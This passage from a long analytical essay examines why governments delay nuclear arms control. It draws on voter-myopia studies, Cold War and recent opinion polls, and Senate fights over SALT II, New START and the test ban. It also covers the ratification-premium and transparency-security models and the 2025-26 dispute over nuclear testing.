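Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war, but Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, thinks it is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. The risk also varies greatly from year to year. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that President Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war at one in three during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In 2022, US agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Leaders have good reason to think about nuclear war during such crises. They are most tempted to postpone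 action in quiet years, when they would have more time to negotiate.

Rendall argues that catastrophe is all but certain in the long run unless something changes. That is true if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but not if it keeps falling. A yearly risk that began at 0.5 percent and halved every ten years would never add up to more than about 10 percent. Rendall accepts that politics or technology could bring the risk down, but complains that governments are making little effort to do so.

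### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) describes how societies misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes. His term adapts the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each gain by taking more until they ruin it. Fishermen on an overfished lake can learn from a few bad seasons and agree on quotas, but societies can't learn this way in time when a catastrophe comes once in centuries, or only once. Wiener thinks this inability to learn from experience is a better argument for acting early than uncertainty is.

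Wiener also points out that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, an unusual gap, whereas ordinary people often worry more than experts about dangers they have recently seen. He notes that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so not every precaution is wise. Defenders of nuclear deterrence make a similar argument against disarmament, which they think would make large conventional wars more likely.

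Psychology explains part of the public's lack of concern. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and few people alive today remember Hiroshima. Rendall cites a 2019 poll in which roughly a quarter of young Russians could not name an occasion when anyone had used a nuclear weapon. A long run without accidents also makes people complacent. NASA officials grew relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, until they lost *Challenger* in 1986. People also underestimate how much larger one death toll is than another. In one experiment, when one war killed eight times as many people as another, participants treated it as only twice as large.

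Some of the neglect may be self-interest rather than error. Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work on fossil fuels. People alive now get the status that comes with nuclear weapons and, many believe, a lower risk of conventional war, while much of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. Rendall's 2026 article, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, uses this to explain why the bomb has been so hard to get rid of. Keeping it can seem worth the risk to every generation, even the last one before deterrence fails.

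These explanations call for different remedies. Better information should help if voters underestimate the risk, but it may do little if they understand the risk and would still rather leave it to their descendants. Rendall concedes that warnings will have limited effect if nuclear weapons are a good bet for the people who have them now. The bet also looks better if deterrence has prevented a third world war, since later generations would have suffered from that war too.

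### What American voters rewarded

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward a government for preventing damage. They combined data on presidential election results, federal spending and disaster damage for nearly every US county across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake contingency plans.

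They then compared each county with itself across elections, after removing anything that affected the whole country in a given year. They also controlled for the damage and for how the county had voted in the previous election. Lasting differences between counties, such as frequent flooding or consistent Republican voting, could not explain the result.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. The government spent about $27,000 on relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote.

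Preparedness spending did reduce damage, though. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. They defined a cycle as the three years before an election, and damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The 1 percent increase cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar spent prevented $7.37 in damage.

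Flood walls last longer than one election cycle, so the estimate also includes savings from later cycles. It assumes that money could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere and that the protection wears out at 6 percent a year. Each cycle's savings therefore count for about two-thirds as much as the previous cycle's, and the total is about $15 for each dollar spent.

The $15 figure is imprecise. The usual margin of error on the 0.105 estimate would put the saving in a single cycle between less than $2 and about $13. The figure is also an average over past projects. Healy and Malhotra point out that the next dollar would save less, since governments probably do the most useful projects first. But even a return of a few dollars would make the actual budget hard to defend. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

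Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief that went to shared services such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending goes to shared services, which could explain much of why voters didn't reward it. Healy and Malhotra had too few cases of preparedness money going to individuals to be sure, and they had no data on media coverage. Short memories don't seem to be the reason, because spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Projects that began and ended within one term also won no votes, so the reason doesn't seem to be that presidents get no credit for projects their successors finish.

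A big enough disaster can change voters' priorities for a while. Experts had called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, including many who lived in places that would get little direct benefit. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there ranked flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but the drop is too large for wording alone to explain.

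Voters may reward prevention more when they can see it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger can see. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. In the 2000 election, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favorable in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only a hint, because the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

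### What voters say they want

Voters look more farsighted when researchers ask them directly. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and helping people afterwards. The median respondent gave about 48 percent to preparedness. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent roughly thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3 percent of the total.

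Bechtel and Mannino also told some respondents, chosen at random, that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave a little over $5 million more to preparedness than respondents who weren't told this. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to support for preparedness, whether people reported the experience or the researchers inferred it from damage records. Patient people favoured prevention more. If the same pattern holds for nuclear weapons, a frightening near miss may build less support for arms control than good evidence that arms control works.

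Politicians may underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators respond to what they think voters want, but they are still more willing to fund relief. The brief recommends campaigning on preparedness as a way to help legislators win re-election.

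That advice may be too optimistic. Respondents give up nothing when they divide an imaginary budget, and a person can sincerely prefer prevention without ever voting on it. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted, while the surveys measured what people would choose when asked. Both results can be right if prevention has low salience, meaning that it isn't prominent in people's minds when they decide what matters most to them. In that case, supporting prevention would neither lose nor win a legislator many votes.

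### How far a flood resembles a nuclear war

Preventing a war has the same political weakness as preventing a flood, because when prevention works, voters cannot see the disaster they avoided. A treaty gives them even less to see than a levee, which is a physical structure.

Floods and storms are common, however. In 95 percent of Healy and Malhotra's observations, a county had suffered at least one event causing $50,000 or more in damage during the previous three years. American voters ignored preparedness for these recurring dangers, and they would probably give even less weight to a danger that few have experienced.

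The comparison with nuclear war is weakest on relief. A president who neglects flood control can still win votes by sending cheques after a flood. After a large nuclear war, there might be no functioning government to send cheques and no election to win. The study shows only that leaders may gain little from preventing a nuclear war, not that they expect to gain from responding to one.

A town can also build a levee on its own, while arms control needs a rival's cooperation, and voters disagree about whether it prevents war at all. Rendall cites research finding that Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favour keeping nuclear weapons. For them, preventing a war means having a strong deterrent, so a president responding to their concern might buy more missiles. Nobody can settle the dispute with a calculation like the one behind the $15 figure, because there has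 been no nuclear war to measure and a treaty covers every county at once, leaving none for comparison.

### Expecting nuclear war without voting on it

In Cold War surveys, many people expected nuclear war, thought it would kill them and did nothing about it. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people surveyed in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. From these answers, Fiske concluded that people gave themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

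She compared them to a friend who had cancer and similar odds, and who went on with her normal life and seldom worried. In the surveys, 77 percent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, which a large protest movement was then demanding. But most people did not write to politicians, sign petitions or join organizations, and there was no sign that they thought their own actions would make any difference.

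According to Rendall, 44 percent of students at the University of New Hampshire thought the chance of nuclear war before 2000 was at least one in two, and 88 percent did not expect or want to survive it. More than half were involved in some social or political cause, but only 12 percent were involved in anything directly related to the arms race.

In research published in 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues asked Americans who had not chosen nuclear war as the country's most important problem why they hadn't. The most common explanation was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were problems now. Many people also said they could do nothing about it.

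Both answers make some sense. Voters can expect the government to act on rising unemployment before the next election, but many do not expect the same for nuclear weapons. Rendall reports that Americans and Russians tend to consider disarmament by all countries desirable but not feasible, largely because they think other countries would block it. In 1987, Britons thought their country was neither responsible for the risk of nuclear war nor able to reduce it. In the terms of Post and colleagues' definition of political will, these publics agree that there is a problem but see no workable solution.

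More recent polls seem to show a similar pattern. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50 percent, though some were probably thinking of terrorism, and such a high number may also mean "I have no idea". Yet FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) found that nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among Americans' concerns. In a 2020 poll of millennials for the Red Cross, only corruption and unemployment drew majorities. CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal* treats such polls as some support for the common view that nuclear war is far down millennials' list of concerns.

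Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made people more afraid of nuclear war. In a survey of 2,538 US adults that November, 69 percent said they were extremely or somewhat concerned about nuclear war within five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That was eight percentage points more than a year earlier and the highest figure since the survey began in 2018. Yet in mid-2022, as Rendall notes, Americans named inflation as the country's top problem by a wide margin. An analysis of Russian social media that year found that people feared the war would escalate but worried most about inflation and empty shelves.

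Pollsters had asked Americans about their expectations of another world war some 200 times by the time *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* appeared. The paper found that concern rose during crises between the big powers and fell when things seemed calm. A politician who sees concern rise can therefore expect it to fall again, possibly before any treaty is ready to sign.

All these results depend heavily on the question asked. In one recent survey of Europeans, 39 percent agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, but 80 percent agreed at least partly that the prospect frightened them. Some people apparently become frightened when a pollster brings it up. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found only 256 suitable studies on the subject since the end of the Cold War, many of them one-offs. Studies have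 found a gap between fearing nuclear war and making it a priority often enough to make the gap believable, but there is much less evidence on what causes it.

### Politicians' own habits of choice

Politicians' own biases may also delay action. In a 2018 study, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their choices with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone as the citizens to common errors of judgment. They stuck more firmly to a policy presented as the status quo and were more inclined to persist with a failing course after investing in it. The wording of a risk also strongly affected their choices, and they weighed present against future rewards differently from the citizens.

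These were general tasks, so they provide little direct evidence about arms control. But nuclear deterrence is a status quo that governments have invested in for eighty years, and a politician with these habits would find it hard to give up even if no voter cared. Longer terms for politicians would not solve this problem, because attachment to existing policy does not depend on when the next election is.

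### Leaders who face no competitive election

Russian and Chinese leaders do not have to win competitive elections, but they have also been slow to accept limits. Bunn notes that China has more than tripled its nuclear force. If elections were the main cause of delay, a ruler who expects to stay in office for decades should be more careful than a president with a four-year term. At the illustrative risk of 0.5 percent a year, a ruler who governs for 25 years faces about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, six times the president's risk. This longer exposure has not made Russian or Chinese leaders noticeably keener on arms control.

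Electoral short-sightedness therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it. An agreement needs every party's consent, so voters' indifference could hold back an American president while something else holds back the Russian or Chinese leader. Rulers without competitive elections also have short-term worries, such as keeping the support of their generals. The argument about passing burdens to later generations applies to these rulers too, because it depends on how long people live, not on how they choose their leaders.

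A leader who doesn't answer to voters can also pursue disarmament, as Mikhail Gorbachev did without ever having to win a popular vote to lead the Soviet Union. Rendall calls him the major exception to a pattern of leaders praising disarmament but doing little about what it would require. Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, made his offers to the West partly because of the country's economic trouble and partly because he was deeply concerned about nuclear war. Stalin was just as free of voters, and he used that freedom to build the bomb as fast as he could.

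## Who at home can stop a leader who wants an agreement?

An American president who believes the warnings and will risk an election over them still cannot make a treaty alone. The Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block a treaty that the other 66 support. Jimmy Carter said that SALT II, the 1979 agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons, took as much negotiation inside the United States as with the Soviet Union. He signed it, but the Senate never voted on it.

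In *Politics over Promise*, Miller (1984) argued that domestic politics had held back arms control as much as any other factor. The theorists who founded the field around 1961 had worried about whether governments would accept arms control as part of security policy, whether anyone could check compliance, and whether the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously. By 1984 most officials accepted arms control, satellites had made checking much easier, and the Soviets had shown they would bargain. Yet between 1971 and 1980 the United States doubled its deployed strategic warheads and the Soviet Union tripled its own.

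### Who has to agree in Washington

The bargaining starts inside the executive branch, before any foreign government sees a proposal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, have no formal vote on a treaty, but presidents assume that the Senate will reject one the chiefs oppose. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for the partial ban of 1963 because he couldn't win the chiefs over. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger did not seriously pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads in the first SALT talks. Miller thinks they held back at least partly because the chiefs and the defence secretary strongly opposed one, although Kissinger blamed the Soviets. The chiefs usually endorse the finished treaty because by then they have removed what they most disliked.

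The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have the most influence over a treaty when it restricts testing. Their directors advise the president on whether old warheads still work, and few senators feel able to contradict them. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration won their support for a test ban by funding a programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments to replace explosive tests, at about $4.5 billion a year.

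Other agencies make an agreement harder to reach by slowing the process down. The State Department, the Pentagon and the White House each want something different from a negotiation, and officials who lose the argument can take it to Congress or the press. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which existed from 1961 to 1999 to argue for arms control, was in Miller's words "a weak player in its own game".

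Elections also cause delay. Gerald Ford put a nearly finished SALT II on hold in 1976 while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination, and later regretted it. A new administration spends about a year reviewing its predecessor's policy. Miller estimated that two years in every four could be bad for arms control. Weapons kept changing in the meantime, and some of the hardest disputes in SALT II were over cruise missiles and other systems that were not on the agenda when the talks began in 1972.

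Miller concluded that only a modest treaty can get past all these people. He acknowledged that the same obstacles protect the United States from bad agreements.

### Moscow and Beijing

Much less is known about the Soviet equivalents. Miller suspected that domestic obstacles were just as important there but found too little evidence to write about them. He does mention one hint from March 1977, when Carter proposed much deeper cuts than Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had agreed to at Vladivostok. Soviet officials said privately that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get the earlier deal and could not easily abandon it. That may have been true, but saying so would also have helped Soviet negotiators resist Carter's proposal.

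In the 1990s, Russia's parliament could block a treaty. Communists and nationalists in the Duma held up START II until Boris Yeltsin left office. Vladimir Putin, who had a friendlier Duma and a tougher reputation, won approval for both START II and the nuclear test ban within months of taking over. The Duma has not been an independent obstacle for many years.

China signed the test ban in 1996 but has not ratified it. Its government has long said the legislature is reviewing the treaty, but the Communist Party leadership controls the legislature, so the delay is the leadership's choice. It is not publicly known whether Chinese generals or weapons scientists have pressed for the delay.

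### Why doves pay more

According to an old saying in American politics, only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse such a committed anti-communist of being soft. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that a dove could have gone too, but "his ticket would have been more expensive".

They start from what each politician wants. A hawk is someone who would give up a lot of consumption at home for an advantage over a rival, and a dove would give up less. In their model, a politician values the outcome at

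(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the share of national resources that goes to the military and *r* is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for consumption. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, multiplied by *g*, which is higher for hawks.

Suppose that both states spend 0.25 and that a treaty would cut both to 0.15. The values of *g* below are invented.

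| | No treaty | Both sides cut | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (*g* = 0.4) | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Senator with the deciding vote (*g* = 1.2) | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Hawk (*g* = 1.6) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.45 |

The senator, the hawkish president and the dovish president all prefer a treaty that both sides keep to no treaty. If the rival cheats, the senator and the hawk would rather have had no treaty, but the dove is still better off because he or she wanted to spend less anyway. The senator cannot judge the rival's intentions as well as the president can. If a hawkish president signs, the senator can infer that the president expects the rival to comply. A dovish president would have signed either way, so that signature tells the senator nothing about whether the rival will comply.

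The dove therefore needs a well-informed hawk in the Senate to vouch for the treaty, and that senator can ask for a concession in return. Suppose this endorser also has a *g* of 1.6 and would gain 0.15 from handing the other party's president a defeat. If the rival will comply, the treaty itself is worth 0.10 to the endorser, so a concession worth just over 0.05 is enough. If the rival will cheat, the concession has to be worth more than 0.25. Other senators can see how large the concession was, so they learn something from the endorsement even though they know it was given in exchange for one.

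This payment, the ratification premium, is usually spending on weapons the treaty does not cover, because an endorser who accepted a dam or a highway would have trouble claiming the treaty was safe. The premium rises as the parties grow more hostile, since the endorser gains more from a defeat.

### The treaty Carter nearly bought

Kreps and colleagues test the argument on two pairs of treaties, each pair with one treaty from a Republican president and one from a Democrat. The first pair is SALT I and SALT II.

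Nixon's agreements of 1972 passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. He promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a new submarine and a new bomber, but Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" both anyway. Carter began his presidency by calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons, and he cancelled that bomber. When he signed SALT II in June 1979, he had the chiefs' support but no hawkish senator to vouch for it. Henry Jackson, the leading Democratic hawk, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, was planning to run for president and came out against the treaty within days.

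That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn offered to support SALT II if Carter raised defence spending by 4 to 5 percent a year above inflation, instead of the planned 3 percent. Carter resisted in public for months, then conceded part of the increase in October and announced a figure of about 4 percent on 12 December. Five days later, Nunn and eighteen other senators wrote that they were still worried about American military strength.

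By then events were making SALT II harder to ratify. In August officials had disclosed a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which had probably been there since the 1960s, and the row delayed the hearings. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, and Carter gave up on a vote. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August, but this is uncertain. A poll by an anti-treaty group that spring found only 20 percent of respondents in favour, and Miller notes that even sympathetic senators were glad to avoid voting.

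### The New START bargain

The second pair is the Moscow Treaty, which George W. Bush signed in 2002, and New START, which Barack Obama signed in 2010. The two treaties were similar.

| | Moscow Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployed long-range warheads | 1,700 to 2,200 | 1,550, counting each bomber as one warhead |
| Warheads that had to be destroyed | None | None |
| Inspections | Relied on an older treaty | New system |
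| Senate vote | No votes against | 71–26 |
| Main promise made to win votes | Verbal assurances | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation over ten years |

New START's warhead limit was 30 percent below the top of the Moscow Treaty's range and 9 percent below the bottom. But New START counted each bomber as one warhead, even though bombers can carry many, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty cut more. Obama's aides expected an easy Senate vote, but they needed at least nine Republicans, and many Republicans doubted that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons had bargained hard.

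Senate Republicans let Jon Kyl of Arizona negotiate for them. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010. Kyl and the administration had at least thirty exchanges over fifteen months. After the Republicans made large gains in the November elections, Obama added another $4.1 billion. He also assured senators that the treaty would not limit missile defences. Kyl still turned the deal down. The administration kept its offer open and won endorsements from another hawk, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and from Republican former secretaries of state.

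Obama had the vote held in December, after the elections but before the new senators arrived. According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), this timing made it politically safe enough for a few moderate Republicans to break with their party. Thirteen Republicans voted yes, and Michael Krepon, a supporter of the treaty, called them "a dwindling breed". In a Pew survey that month, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

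The two pairs fit the theory, but they are only four cases, and they differed in more than the president's reputation. The Soviet Union looked more threatening in 1979 than in 1972, and Russia had invaded Georgia two years before New START. New START's inspections also gave senators more to question. Nixon had to concede little at home for his treaty, partly because he had not asked for a limit on multiple warheads. The theory is most convincing about how presidents bargain for support, and less so about how much of what they concede is due to being a dove.

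### Does the payment defeat the purpose?

In *New START Ratification*, Kristensen complained in 2010 that a handful of senators were using questions about verification to "extort billions of dollars" for favourite projects. His complaint was reasonable if arms control is meant to reduce spending on nuclear weapons. Kreps and colleagues accept that such payments partly cancel the cuts and that a dovish leader may end up with a bigger military effort than a moderate would.

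But the money for laboratories and factories did not raise the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads, and the treaty still brought inspectors to Russian missile bases. Obama agreed that some modernisation was necessary, so the United States would probably have spent part of the $85 billion anyway. Russia does not seem to have objected to the spending. A government that mainly wants to know what weapons its rival has, and to keep the numbers predictable, can reasonably accept this spending in return for a treaty.

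Obama's bargain got New START through but did not make the next treaty any easier, and its weakness was that the modernisation could outlast the treaty. The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States would complete the modernisation programmes it had begun under the treaty (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also listed expanding current forces among the options now open. He criticised the treaty for leaving out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which the Senate had wanted a later agreement to cover. In 2010, a Hudson Institute paper had urged senators to rule out any further cuts with Russia until Moscow changed its approach to those weapons.

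### The test ban in the Senate

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted the Senate to deal with other treaties first and refused to take up the test ban for two years.

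In September 1999 Democrats demanded a vote on the treaty, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly agreed to hold one within two weeks. Republican opponents, including Kyl, had been quietly counting votes for months and knew they would win. When the Democrats realised this, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay, and Clinton asked for one too, but a group of conservatives refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Every Democrat who voted yes or no supported it, but only four Republicans did.

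The opponents mainly argued that nobody could reliably detect very small explosions, so Russia or China could cheat while the United States complied. They also doubted that simulations could replace testing for American warheads, which the country's allies depended on. The laboratory directors said the new programme was going well but that they could not yet promise it would succeed. Since the treaty had no end date, the opponents thought the risk would be permanent.

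Supporters replied that the United States had tested more than a thousand times, far more than China, so a ban would preserve its lead in knowledge. They said tests too small to detect would be of limited use to a country developing advanced weapons. The treaty also allowed any member to leave on six months' notice, so the United States could withdraw if a serious fault appeared in its stockpile. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported ratification, while six former defence secretaries opposed it.

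Clinton had paid the laboratories and won over the chiefs, but he had no senator like Nunn or Corker. It is hard to say whether such a senator could have saved the treaty. Many Republicans had serious doubts about the warheads, and many also disliked Clinton, whom the Senate had tried and acquitted on impeachment charges that February.

### Presidents who did not ask

Some later presidents did not try to get the treaty ratified. George W. Bush opposed ratification, though he continued the halt to testing that had begun in 1992. Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but in eight years he never brought the treaty to a Senate vote.

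| President and agreement | What he did | Blocked, or did not press? |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, ban on all tests | Gave it up for a partial ban | Blocked before any Senate vote |
| Ford, SALT II | Shelved it in an election year | Did not press |
| Carter, SALT II | Signed it and bargained for votes | Blocked, after a delay partly of his own making |
| Clinton, test ban | Signed it and lost the vote | Blocked |
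| Bush, test ban | Opposed it | Did not want it |
| Obama, test ban | Promised to seek approval | Did not press |

Carter and Obama show how hard it can be to tell a leader who is blocked from one who lacks the will. The Senate blocked Carter on the terms he was willing to offer, but he might have won if he had met Nunn's demands in July. Obama had just seen how much it took to get New START, a far less controversial treaty than the test ban, through the Senate, and he probably expected to lose on the test ban. A president who expects defeat will hold a treaty back, as will one who doesn't much care about it. Post and colleagues recommend looking for signs such as staff time and bargaining with the people who can block a treaty, which help to tell the two apart. Obama made that effort for New START but not for the test ban.

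### Forty-four states with a veto

The treaty's own rules multiply these domestic obstacles, because it takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s. The aim was to include every country that might be able to build a bomb, but the rule gives each of the 44 a veto.

In February 2026 the treaty had 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to enforce it. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but have no ratification in force, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Governments that want to keep the option of testing can point to the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999, and China has had little reason to ratify before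 the United States.

Russia had ratified in 2000. In October 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Putin suggested withdrawing the ratification to match the American position, and the Duma unanimously approved this within two weeks. Putin signed the law on 2 November. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. Putin himself wanted the change, so no veto player was involved.

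American presidents can also leave agreements much more easily than they can join them. Donald Trump withdrew from two arms control treaties in his first term without asking the Senate to vote.

### "On an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 Trump said that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In his February 2026 speech, DiNanno said Trump was referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also accused it of hiding its work by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

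China denied it. Its ambassador in Vienna pointed out that the CTBTO had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That is weak evidence of innocence, because the CTBTO's network can identify only explosions above about 500 tons of TNT. The CTBTO did record two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, but said it could not judge their cause with confidence. The American case relied partly on a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna.

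*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and would neither confirm nor refute the US charge that China had conducted a nuclear test. Liang also cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which estimated that decoupling in hard rock, like that at China's test site, reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. According to the same study, tests of 100 to 1,000 tons could help a country improve its warhead designs, so a country could benefit from hiding one.

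The argument became more heated that autumn. In announcing an event on 8 October, the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing an illusion "created by an unverifiable treaty". At the event Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that the monitoring system could not verify a ban on explosions of every size, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The next day Daryl Kimball, the association's director, replied in its report *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the treaty provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but that nobody can use them because the United States and eight other states have not ratified it.

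Yeaw is right that distant instruments can miss a very small test, and inspectors might too. But the treaty's critics are judging it without inspections, one of its main tools, which American ratification would help make available. The US government is still trying to improve detection. In May it joined France and Britain in proposing talks on better monitoring. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to make small nuclear tests easier to recognise (NNSA, 2026).

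By early October the United States had not carried out its threat to test. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes experts who expected that if it did, other countries would follow and catch up with American knowledge. The treaty's supporters had made the same argument in 1999. Kimball thought that Trump would also face substantial opposition in Congress. Even if the Senate changed its mind about the treaty, inspectors could not go to China's test site until eight other governments, including those of China and North Korea, had ratified it as well.

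## Why do rivals refuse limits that could benefit both?

Two leaders who face no opposition at home may still fail to agree on limits that would help both. If two rivals each build 500 missiles, the balance between them is the same as if they had built none, but both have paid for the missiles. A bargain should be possible even when one side would win the race, because the other could concede in advance what it expects to lose, and both would save the cost of racing. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, and ask why states make so few bargains of this kind.

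Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole reason rivals refuse limits, because a government can remove the other side's fear by letting inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch violations quickly, so neither side would have to trust the other. They would also cost very little compared with an arms race. The main question is therefore why governments refuse inspectors.

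Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals refuse these limits because inspectors would learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also sees how well guarded it is, what other weapons are there and where a bomb would do the most damage. Inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may therefore also expose it to attack, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. The Soviet Union faced this problem with the Baruch Plan in 1946.

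### A deal without inspectors

Norland and Sudmark, the invented rivals whose test ban went unsigned, can stand in for the two states in Coe and Vaynman's model. They are bargaining over something both want, such as influence over the countries between them, which is worth 1 in total in each period. Only Sudmark can build a new weapon. (In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the results are similar when both sides can arm.)

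In each period, Norland offers Sudmark a share. Sudmark accepts or refuses, and then decides whether to work secretly on the weapon. If the work succeeds, everyone finds out, because Sudmark wants to use its new strength to demand more. If it fails, Norland may still detect the attempt. Norland can also stop bargaining and do something costly, such as attacking Sudmark, imposing sanctions or building more weapons of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat these options alike.

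Without a deal, Sudmark works on the weapon whenever it can, and Norland either tolerates this or takes costly action. Under a deal, Sudmark does not work on the weapon, and Norland offers it a larger share in return. Norland stops making these offers if it catches Sudmark cheating.

Suppose Norland has no inspectors and relies on spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 says that a deal is then possible if and only if

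δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff in the next period is worth now, as a fraction of the same payoff today | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's work produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that Norland detects an attempt that failed | 0.1 or 0.5 |
| k | Cost to Sudmark of one period's work | 0.5 |
| S | What the deal saves: the total value available, minus what the two sides would get without a deal | 3 |
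| W | What Sudmark could expect from a conflict once it has the weapon | 17 |
| V | What Sudmark gets if Norland catches it and the deal ends | 5 |

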